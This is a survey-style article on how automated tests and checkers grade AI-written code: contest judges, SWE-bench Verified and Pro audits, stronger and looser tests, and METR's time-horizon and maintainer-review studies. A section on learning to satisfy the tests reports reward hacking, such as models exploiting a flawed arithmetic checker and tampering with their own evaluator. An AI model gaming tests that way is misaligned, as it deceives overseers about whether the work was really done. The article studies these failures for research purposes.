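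Their main experiments used mathematics problems, with a checker that often rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. To estimate *g* during training, they had a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. The forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points for each of the four models they tried. In a harsher experiment with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, uncorrected training lowered a model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

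Gupta and Joshi point to another study in which the forward correction failed even with the exact error rates, which don't identify the specific answers a checker gets wrong. In that study, the reference answers were wrong and matched mistakes the model tended to make.

### When the same wrong program always passes

Errors in contest tests are rarely random, because the same program gets the same verdict each time, apart from some variation in running times. If the tests for Backspace miss the mistake in the hurried contestant's program, that program will earn the full reward every time the model writes it.

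If a group contains three hurried programs that pass the tests but are incorrect, two correct programs and eleven that fail, the five that pass all receive the same reward. Training therefore reinforces the incorrect programs as strongly as the correct ones. If the group contains hurried programs but no correct ones, training reinforces only the hurried programs.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the author fixed the main analyses before seeing the results. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a very small model, on 250 short exercises from MBPP. Each exercise comes with about three tests, and a later project, MBPP+, had generated about 105 more for each. Five training runs of 400 steps used only the original tests, and another five used only the extra tests, with the same tasks, random seeds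 and computing. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all ten models on 292 exercises that none had trained on.

The models trained on the weaker tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward but scored only 0.2 points lower on the new exercises. Zhang's upper bound for that gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that the plan had set as the limit for a negligible difference.

Training improved these models by only two or three points on new MBPP exercises and less than two on the others, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of the gain. The experiment rules out a large absolute effect on a tiny model in a short run, but it provides little evidence of how much weak tests would harm a model that had much more to learn.

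Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected. Only about 48% (uncertainty range 36% to 61%) were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty, used inputs that broke the exercise's rules, or ran into time limits. The estimate had been as high as 69% before the audit's rules were final.

Training with the weak tests seems to have left the models' old mistakes in place rather than taught them new ones. Nine of the 11 most common kinds of mistake were at least as frequent in accepted programs from untrained models as in those from trained models. The share of rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected did not grow over 400 training steps. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although one of these experiments could easily have missed a modest rise.

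Exercises whose tests reward incorrect programs are fairly easy to identify before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 exercises where at least one program did this, 46% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 exercises would remove about half of all rewards given to programs that fail the extra tests.

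He and colleagues found a larger effect on contest problems. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B with the same settings on the same set of about 5,000 problems, one using the TACO tests and the other using HardTests. They then evaluated both on the same 105 LiveCodeBench problems as before.

| Tests used for the reward | Solved with one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
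| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With one attempt, the copies differ by only two or three problems, which could be chance. Within ten attempts, they differ by about eight, which is less likely to be chance, but each copy was trained only once. The two studies could both be right. TACO's tests reject many correct programs as well as accepting wrong ones, and contest problems are harder than MBPP exercises, so a larger share of the passing programs will be wrong.

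### Learning only from failures

Sometimes the only available tests are so weak that passing them is poor evidence that a program is correct, but failing one still proves it wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had Qwen3-4B write programs for three collections of contest problems. Of the programs that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on CodeContests, 24% on LiveCodeBench and 65% on TACO.

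The NOPO method lowers the probability of programs that fail the tests, which makes the rest of the model's output more likely. It never rewards a program for passing. This could easily go wrong, because penalizing failures doesn't show the model how to write a correct program, and it might just make new mistakes. NOPO has two safeguards against this.

The first depends on the group, because NOPO multiplies the push by the share of the group's attempts that passed. If 4 of 16 passed, the failures get a quarter of the full push, and if none passed, they get no push.

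The other safeguard weakens the push as a failing program becomes rarer. If *r* is the program's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, the strength of the push is proportional to

2*r*ᵝ / (1 + *r*ᵝ),

where β controls how sharply the push fades. It equals 1 when the probability has not changed and approaches 0 as the program becomes much less likely than it was at first.

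Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with ordinary GRPO, using only public tests for the reward in both. The table shows the share of CodeContests problems for which Qwen3-4B wrote at least one correct program.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

With one attempt per problem, the model trained with GRPO did much better than the untrained model, even though about a fifth of the passing programs were wrong when training began. Training with even weak tests can help a model solve more problems on the first attempt. But GRPO also narrowed the range of programs the model wrote, so with 512 attempts per problem it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

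NOPO kept the model's attempts varied, and the benefit carried over to other problems. After training on CodeContests with NOPO, the model solved 32.1% of a separate set of Codeforces problems within 16 attempts, compared with 24.6% after training with GRPO. Varied attempts help a contest system that can try many programs and has a reliable judge to pick out a correct one. GRPO would be better for someone who needs a single working program and has no good way to check it.

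### Learning to satisfy the tests

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts at the task. A model can also learn to earn rewards without attempting the task, for instance by writing programs that recognise particular test inputs or by interfering with the checking code. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes it, and that the worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger. They describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems also rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

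The gaps in the MBPP tests differ from one exercise to another, which probably explains why Zhang's models did not get worse. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise is useless for the rest. In the arithmetic experiment, one trick worked on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to use it on the next. In the MBPP exercise with the largest persistent gap, all 55 of the definitely wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one way to pass even those tests. A larger model in a longer run might still find a more general trick.

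Tampering with the checker works on any problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a small model that could alter its own evaluator eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Models can also learn to cheat this way by imitating a teacher's solutions. In another study, only 1.2% of the worked solutions that models had imitated contained such cheating, yet two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

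Contest judging has some built-in protection against cheating, because a submission cannot access files or the network or tamper with the judge. Rewarding only programs that pass every test also helps. If a model earned part of the reward for each Backspace test it passed, and many tests held a single pair with the answer NO, a program that always printed NO would score well. Yang and colleagues chose an all-or-nothing reward for this reason. However, hard problems then produce fewer mixed groups, because a nearly correct program earns nothing.

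Hidden tests make it harder to tailor a program to known inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compared checkers on a set of deliberately wrong programs for simple tasks. A checker that ran only the visible tests accepted 26% of the programs, and one that also ran hidden tests accepted none. The result covers only the mistakes Ray thought to include, and Ray did not train a language model with either checker.

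If hidden tests never change, they can reward the same mistake throughout training. Suppose a wrong program fails on 1% of random inputs. A set of 100 random tests has about a 37% chance of missing the mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If a fixed set misses it, the program will pass every time the model writes it, but if a generator makes 100 new tests for each training step, the program will pass only about 37% of the time. The generator also needs to produce varied inputs, because new tests don't help if none of them can expose the mistake.

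## How changes to real software are tested, and how the tests fail

A test generator for a contest problem can keep making new tests because a reference solution supplies the right answer to each one. Software projects rarely have a reference solution. When developers fix a bug, they usually write a few tests for it by hand, and researchers reuse those tests to decide whether an AI system has fixed the same bug.

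### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users open issues to report bugs and request features. A developer who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers review it before merging it into the code. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, consists of 2,294 issues that developers resolved this way. They come from 12 Python projects, including Django, a toolkit for building websites, and SymPy, a library for algebra.

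OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the grading. An AI agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It edits the code, and these edits are its patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent cannot see. Tests in the first group failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch breaks something else. The patch must pass every test in both groups.

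This works well for one SymPy issue, in which the function kernS crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers' test runs kernS on that text and checks that it returns the right expression. Anyone who reads the issue would aim for this result, and any reasonable fix would pass.

However, this test only had to distinguish SymPy before the fix from SymPy after it. A patch that handled this one expression and no others would also pass. Contest setters have to anticipate the mistakes that thousands of strangers might make in their programs, whereas the developer who repaired kernS only needed to confirm that an existing fix worked.

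### Contest tests and project tests compared

| | Programming contest | Software project |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A statement with exact formats and limits | An issue, often with details missing |
| Right answers | A reference solution computes them for any legal input | A developer writes them into each test |
| Coverage | Many tests, aimed at likely mistakes | A few tests for the change, plus older tests of other features |
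| Running the tests | One small program, usually within seconds | A large project, with all the software it depends on |
| Qualities the tests miss | Readability, which hardly matters after the contest | Readability and ease of maintenance, which matter for years |

The gaps in the requirements are large. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task. At least one of the three found the issue seriously underspecified in 38.3% of tasks, and at least one thought the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these and other reasons and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on Verified. One person's objection was enough to discard a task, so some good tasks were probably lost. Verified was also somewhat easier, but scores rose even among tasks of similar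 difficulty.

A project may have thousands of older tests, but a benchmark usually runs only some of them. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an audit called PatchDiff, which ran all the available developer tests on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The extra tests showed that 68 were wrong.

Running project tests is also harder than running a contest program. Each task needs the right versions of the project's supporting software, and some tests pass or fail unpredictably. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) ran every set of tests three times when building a later benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, and dropped any test that did not pass each time. Even so, the benchmark's grading scripts for projects written in Go ran the tests for the whole project and sometimes ran out of memory or time. In some Python projects, the testing tool started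 up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crashed without running anything.

Project maintainers also sometimes turn down patches that pass every test, because of how the code is written.

### Correct fixes that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts.

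| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check features the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500, and some of the 362 unaudited tasks may also be flawed.

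One task with a narrow test comes from Pylint, which checks Python code. Its companion tool, pyreverse, draws diagrams of programs, and a user wanted the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and the new test file imports that function by name, though the name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that produces perfect diagrams without such a function fails because the test file can't load. An online judge would have the same flaw if it rejected every Backspace program that lacked a function called match_from_end.

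The tests for a benchmark task on the SymPy function nthroot_mod are too wide. The function looks for whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and a given number *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. A user reported this, and a developer's pull request fixed it along with two other issues. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description covers only the missing zero, so models often fixed that and then failed the tests for the other two.

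An agent can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original fix. In one Django task, the tests depend on a parameter called edit_only that the issue does not require. During the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

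*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated how common over-strict tests are in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It had two language models read each task's description and tests and judge whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. Both models answered yes for 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

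On tasks that people had already assessed, the pair flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of those without. If these rates held throughout Verified, the misses and false alarms would nearly cancel out, leaving the estimate at about 23%. But the assessed tasks were clear cases, and none of the tasks used to measure false alarms came from Pro.

Aggarwal and Hu also had a language model loosen the tests. In one flagged Django task, a date-selection widget crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The original test requires the repaired widget to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returned the date as entered, which the widget already does with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

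The study then reran 2,186 patches from leading agents that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% passed the loosened versions. That figure is an upper limit on the share of correct patches, because looser tests probably also accepted some incorrect ones. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a case related to the reported bug.

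### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, built by the data company Scale AI, has larger tasks. Across the whole benchmark, the developers' fixes average 107 lines in four files. The public part contains 731 tasks from 11 projects. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent the earlier benchmark's problems by adding a list of requirements to each task and naming the functions that the tests use. These additions make a task look more like a contest problem than an ordinary bug report.

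The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks and left the final decision to a researcher, who judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

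Some tests required details that the task description omitted or contradicted. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task that asks for one space while the hidden test expects two. Other tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The two reviews differed most on this problem, which the engineers chose as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

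OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks without identifying the faulty tasks, so other researchers cannot check each judgment.

Later in 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a task valid if its tests accept every solution that follows the instructions and reject all others. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The table counts each task once, under its main problem.

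| Main problem | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading scripts or software environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions do not state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but that does not mean 66% of the grades were wrong. About half had problems with the scripts or environment, and many of the repairs to these tasks only stopped a script from running unnecessary tests.

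Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks the final audits had flagged. If the instructions left something out, the engineers added it, and they did not change any test to match the instructions. A second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix then wrote a solution from the new text, and the repair counted only if that solution passed.

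In one of the repaired tasks, a program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to use the name of an application's folder if the program could not read the application's name. For a folder called Sample.app, agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". Once the instructions said to remove the ".app", all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

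Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark. The repairs alone cannot explain the rise from 80.3%, because the model was newer, the team had discarded 89 tasks, and the original fixes had been public since before the models were trained. Still, faulty tasks evidently accounted for many of the earlier failures. Of 27 tasks whose instructions the team repaired, 18 were ones that no system it ran had solved in the original version. After the repairs, every leading system solved 15 of those 18.

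### Wrong fixes that pass

Django's escape function makes text safe to display on a web page. One issue was a request to change the format of its output. Another function, urlize, turns web addresses into links and has to undo the escaping first. The developers changed both functions, but the agent Trae changed only escape, so urlize still undid the old format. Trae's patch passed because the project's tests checked only the output of escape.

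Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, describe this case and a systematic way to find others like it. They made small changes to the developers' fixes so that the code behaved differently, then ran the original tests. On 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least one altered version passed. Contest setters also use deliberately wrong programs to find gaps in their tests. After the researchers added 1,014 tests across 211 tasks, the scores of the ten best agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

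*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a larger effect. In its method, a language model first writes tests based on the issue and the developers' fix, then adds tests that run relevant lines the earlier ones skipped. Next, it writes plausible but wrong patches that pass all these tests, and adds a new test to catch each patch.

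Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's own tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

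Adding tests aimed at wrong patches helped more than adding tests for the skipped lines. The basic set of new tests caught at least one bad patch on 190 tasks. Tests for the skipped lines raised this to 198, and tests aimed at wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault changes.

If all the rejections were justified, 19.8% would be the false discovery rate, the share of passing patches that are wrong. That figure also allows a rough estimate of the false positive rate, the share of wrong patches that pass. Thirty agents with 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those failed patches were wrong, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, or 36%. If some were correct, the share would be higher.

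Passing the original tests would then multiply the odds that a patch is correct by at most 2.8, compared with four to eight for the older copies of contest tests. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the best agents' wrong patches are probably close to correct and so hard to catch, whereas many of the contest programs came from people of all abilities.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, and on 97 of them the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed. When Dan and colleagues later repaired that benchmark, they identified weak tests as the main problem in at most 34 of 731 tasks. They looked for weak tests mainly by comparing documents, without writing wrong patches to see whether they would pass, and they generally discarded tasks with weak tests instead of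 adding new tests. The 99.4% score on the repaired benchmark may therefore include a fair number of wrong patches.

### Stronger tests can reject correct fixes

Pytest, a tool for running Python tests, used to crash when it displayed certain binary data in a strict mode. The developers' fix displays the data safely and shortens it to 42 characters. One test that Yu and colleagues generated required the output to be at most 42 characters, although the bug report mentions no limit, so a fix that safely displayed 60 characters would have failed.

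The team inspected all 500 tasks, found new tests of this kind on 53, and corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, so most of the result does not depend on the corrections. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests. The share of correct patches that the new tests reject could be quite different.

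Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. Another Django issue is a request for a new way to pass a database password to a separate program. The developers' fix first converts the password to text, and 25 patches that passed the original test leave out this step. They work when the password is already text, as it is in the original test, but fail the new test, which uses other kinds of value, such as whole numbers. In a contest, the problem statement would specify whether a password could be a number, and the validator would enforce it. The issue, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't specify this, so it is unclear whether the 25 patches are wrong or the new test is unfair.

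The PatchDiff researchers often ran into this uncertainty. They generated tests to compare the 877 passing patches with the developers' fixes and found that 260 behaved differently. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

### Faulty benchmarks and the limits of testing

Many of these failures come from flaws in how researchers built the benchmarks, which better engineering can remove. The SymPy task was unfair because its description covered only one of the three issues that the developer who wrote the original fix knew about. Other errors came from the grading software. Wu and colleagues cite UTBoost, a study in which correcting the program that reads test results changed the verdict on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches.

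Newly written tasks can still be underspecified. The task descriptions in the DeepSWE benchmark were written from scratch and reviewed, but *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified descriptions in 29 of its 113 tasks. The audit counted a requirement as ambiguous if the description did not state it and most of the models that passed the task had ignored it.

No finite set of tests can rule out every mistake, in a contest or in a software project. A contest statement defines the right answer for every legal input, so setters can add tests without making the judge unfair, as long as their reference solution and validator are correct. But when a project's issue report doesn't specify the right behaviour, a new test may reject reasonable solutions because they differ from one developer's choice.

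Changing the tests in SWE-bench Verified can substantially lower or raise the scores of leading agents. Stronger tests lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 percentage points. Counting every patch that passed loosened tests would raise the scores of the 30 leading submissions by 6.6 to 12 points. The same test can be both too strict and too weak if it demands an irrelevant detail but misses a serious bug.

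People do not always agree on whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches produced by automatic repair programs, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62%. The developers did not maintain the projects being patched, so they may have lacked useful knowledge.

Sometimes a test checks for a requirement that did not exist when the work began. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether this was intended. The developers decided to phase the setting out and agreed on the wording of a warning while discussing the pull request. Their test checks for that exact wording, which an agent starting from the user's question could not have known. OpenAI used this task to show why SWE-bench needed screening, but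 the developers had followed normal practice by writing the test after deciding what the software should do.

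## Whether contest progress was faster, and whether verification explains it

A contest ranks an AI system against people, while SWE-bench measures the share of tasks the system solves. First place in a contest and 80% on SWE-bench therefore don't show which skill grew faster. A fair comparison needs a measure that applies to both, and one candidate is the time each task takes a person.

### Contest problems and software tasks on one scale

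METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve that predicts each agent's success from the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

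Let *h* be the agent's horizon, *t* the time a person needs, and *d* = log₂(*t*/*h*) the number of doublings between them. The predicted success rate is

1 / (1 + eᵝᵈ),

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Individual tasks vary a lot, however. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

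In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to existing benchmarks, including the contest problems in LiveCodeBench. By this measure, contest skill was not growing unusually fast. The best models' horizons on contest problems, mathematics, science questions and METR's own software tasks ranged from about 50 minutes to over 200 and were doubling every two to six months. The software tasks were in the middle of the group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months.

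The comparison is rough. METR worked mostly from published scores, and it warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy. The contest data also lacked some of the best early models. More importantly, programs scored both the contest problems and the software tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about work that only people can judge.

Even when time horizons grow at the same rate, progress can look faster in contests. LiveCodeBench's β is much higher than 0.6, probably because its hard problems are harder in ways other than length. If β were 1.2, for example, doubling the horizon would raise success on a task from 50% to 77%, compared with 65% if β were 0.6. Contest problems also take people a few hours at most, so a horizon that keeps doubling soon exceeds them all, whereas a software project can take years.

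AI reached the top level in programming contests first, but there is no good evidence that it improved faster at contests than at software tasks that a program can grade.

### What coding agents can do now

Horizons have grown a great deal since 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks.

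A leading coding agent can now often complete, without help, a well-specified software task that would take a skilled person one or two working days.

Agents succeed less often at everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

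In these figures, the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. If β is about 0.6, as on METR's tasks, the horizon doubled roughly every three to four months. So agents were much less capable in everyday work than on METR's tasks, but may have been improving about as fast.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees about the growth. Naam calculates that agents complete 80% of tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tasks would give a figure 33 times OpenAI's. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. Both calculations could be right if agents improved quickly on long tasks but kept making occasional mistakes on short ones.

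Much of the 33-fold gap may come from how it is measured. METR's testers are skilled but new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours might then take an OpenAI researcher one hour. Everything else that makes real work harder, including weaker checking, would then account for only a factor of about three.

Many people now work alongside agents instead of having them work alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. The task has an unusually clear measure of success, since anyone can time the script.

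### The same patches, graded by tests and by people

Grading one set of patches twice, first with tests and then with human reviewers, is more informative than comparing contest problems with software projects, which differ in many ways at once. The task length, the amount of computing and the model's training are the same for both grades.

METR did this in August 2025 with 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The maintainers' original fixes had taken 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to resolve the issues without seeing the maintainers' tests. Its code passed those tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

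METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, and none was ready to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of problem.

| Problem | 11 that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
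| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

With only four pull requests in the last column, each one counts for 25 percentage points. Still, apart from problems with the main function, the problems were about as common whether or not the code passed. Passing the maintainers' tests was evidently a poor indicator of the qualities those tests did not check.

The code that passed was still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make it ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough judgements by people who did not maintain the projects. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a simple agent.

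In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

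Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all of these, but the maintainers would have merged only 68%. METR used this figure as its baseline, so a model received an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

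Some rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the bug. Better tests could catch false positives of the last two kinds. So the gap comes partly from weak tests and partly from qualities that are hard to test.

METR says the result does not show that agents cannot write acceptable patches. A human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the code, but the agents got one attempt and no feedback. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the problems. The review was somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

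METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. In a check of 27 issues, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Later audits found many more over-strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

### Whether the gap is growing

If verification made models learn faster, their patches' test scores should rise faster than the rate at which maintainers would merge them. METR's adjusted merge rate did rise more slowly than the test score, with a gap of 9.6 percentage points a year. This is weak evidence because the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

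When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with both zero and the original 9.6. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the best of Anthropic's models, but its code quality was much worse than theirs. Code quality can evidently improve without an exact test for it, and some companies have improved it more than others.

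Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, found no such improvement. They compared an older and a newer model from both Anthropic and DeepSeek on tasks from a smaller version of SWE-bench. The newer models fixed more issues, but on the tasks that both models in a pair solved, two tools that inspect code for likely problems showed no consistent difference in quality.

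The study could easily have missed an improvement. One tool, CodeQL, gave the two Anthropic models the same score on 66 of 71 tasks. Even if the newer model had done better on all of the other five, the result would not have been statistically significant. CodeQL also rated about half of the human fixes as making the code worse, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches, so its warnings poorly predict what maintainers accept.

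### Other explanations for the lag

Tasks that a program can score tend to be easier in other ways too. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR on how its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks don't involve working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. A model could do better on such tasks even if automatic scoring made no difference. Several of these other explanations lead to predictions that verification does not.

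#### More worked solutions to learn from

Contest sites have collected solutions for decades. If these examples explain AI's success, models should do badly wherever examples are scarce, even if tests are available. In *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) cite a case in which Qwen 2.5 Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, solved 83% of the HumanEval exercises in Python but only 27% in D, a much less common language. A computer can run tests in either language, so verification alone would not predict such a large gap.

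The same thing happens inside companies whose private code uses custom libraries. A model may have rarely or never seen a library's functions, and it often invents them. Models also mix up versions of public libraries. Gu and colleagues describe Claude 3.7 trying one fix after another for a web application, when the only problem was that the code imported a function from the module used by an older version of the library.

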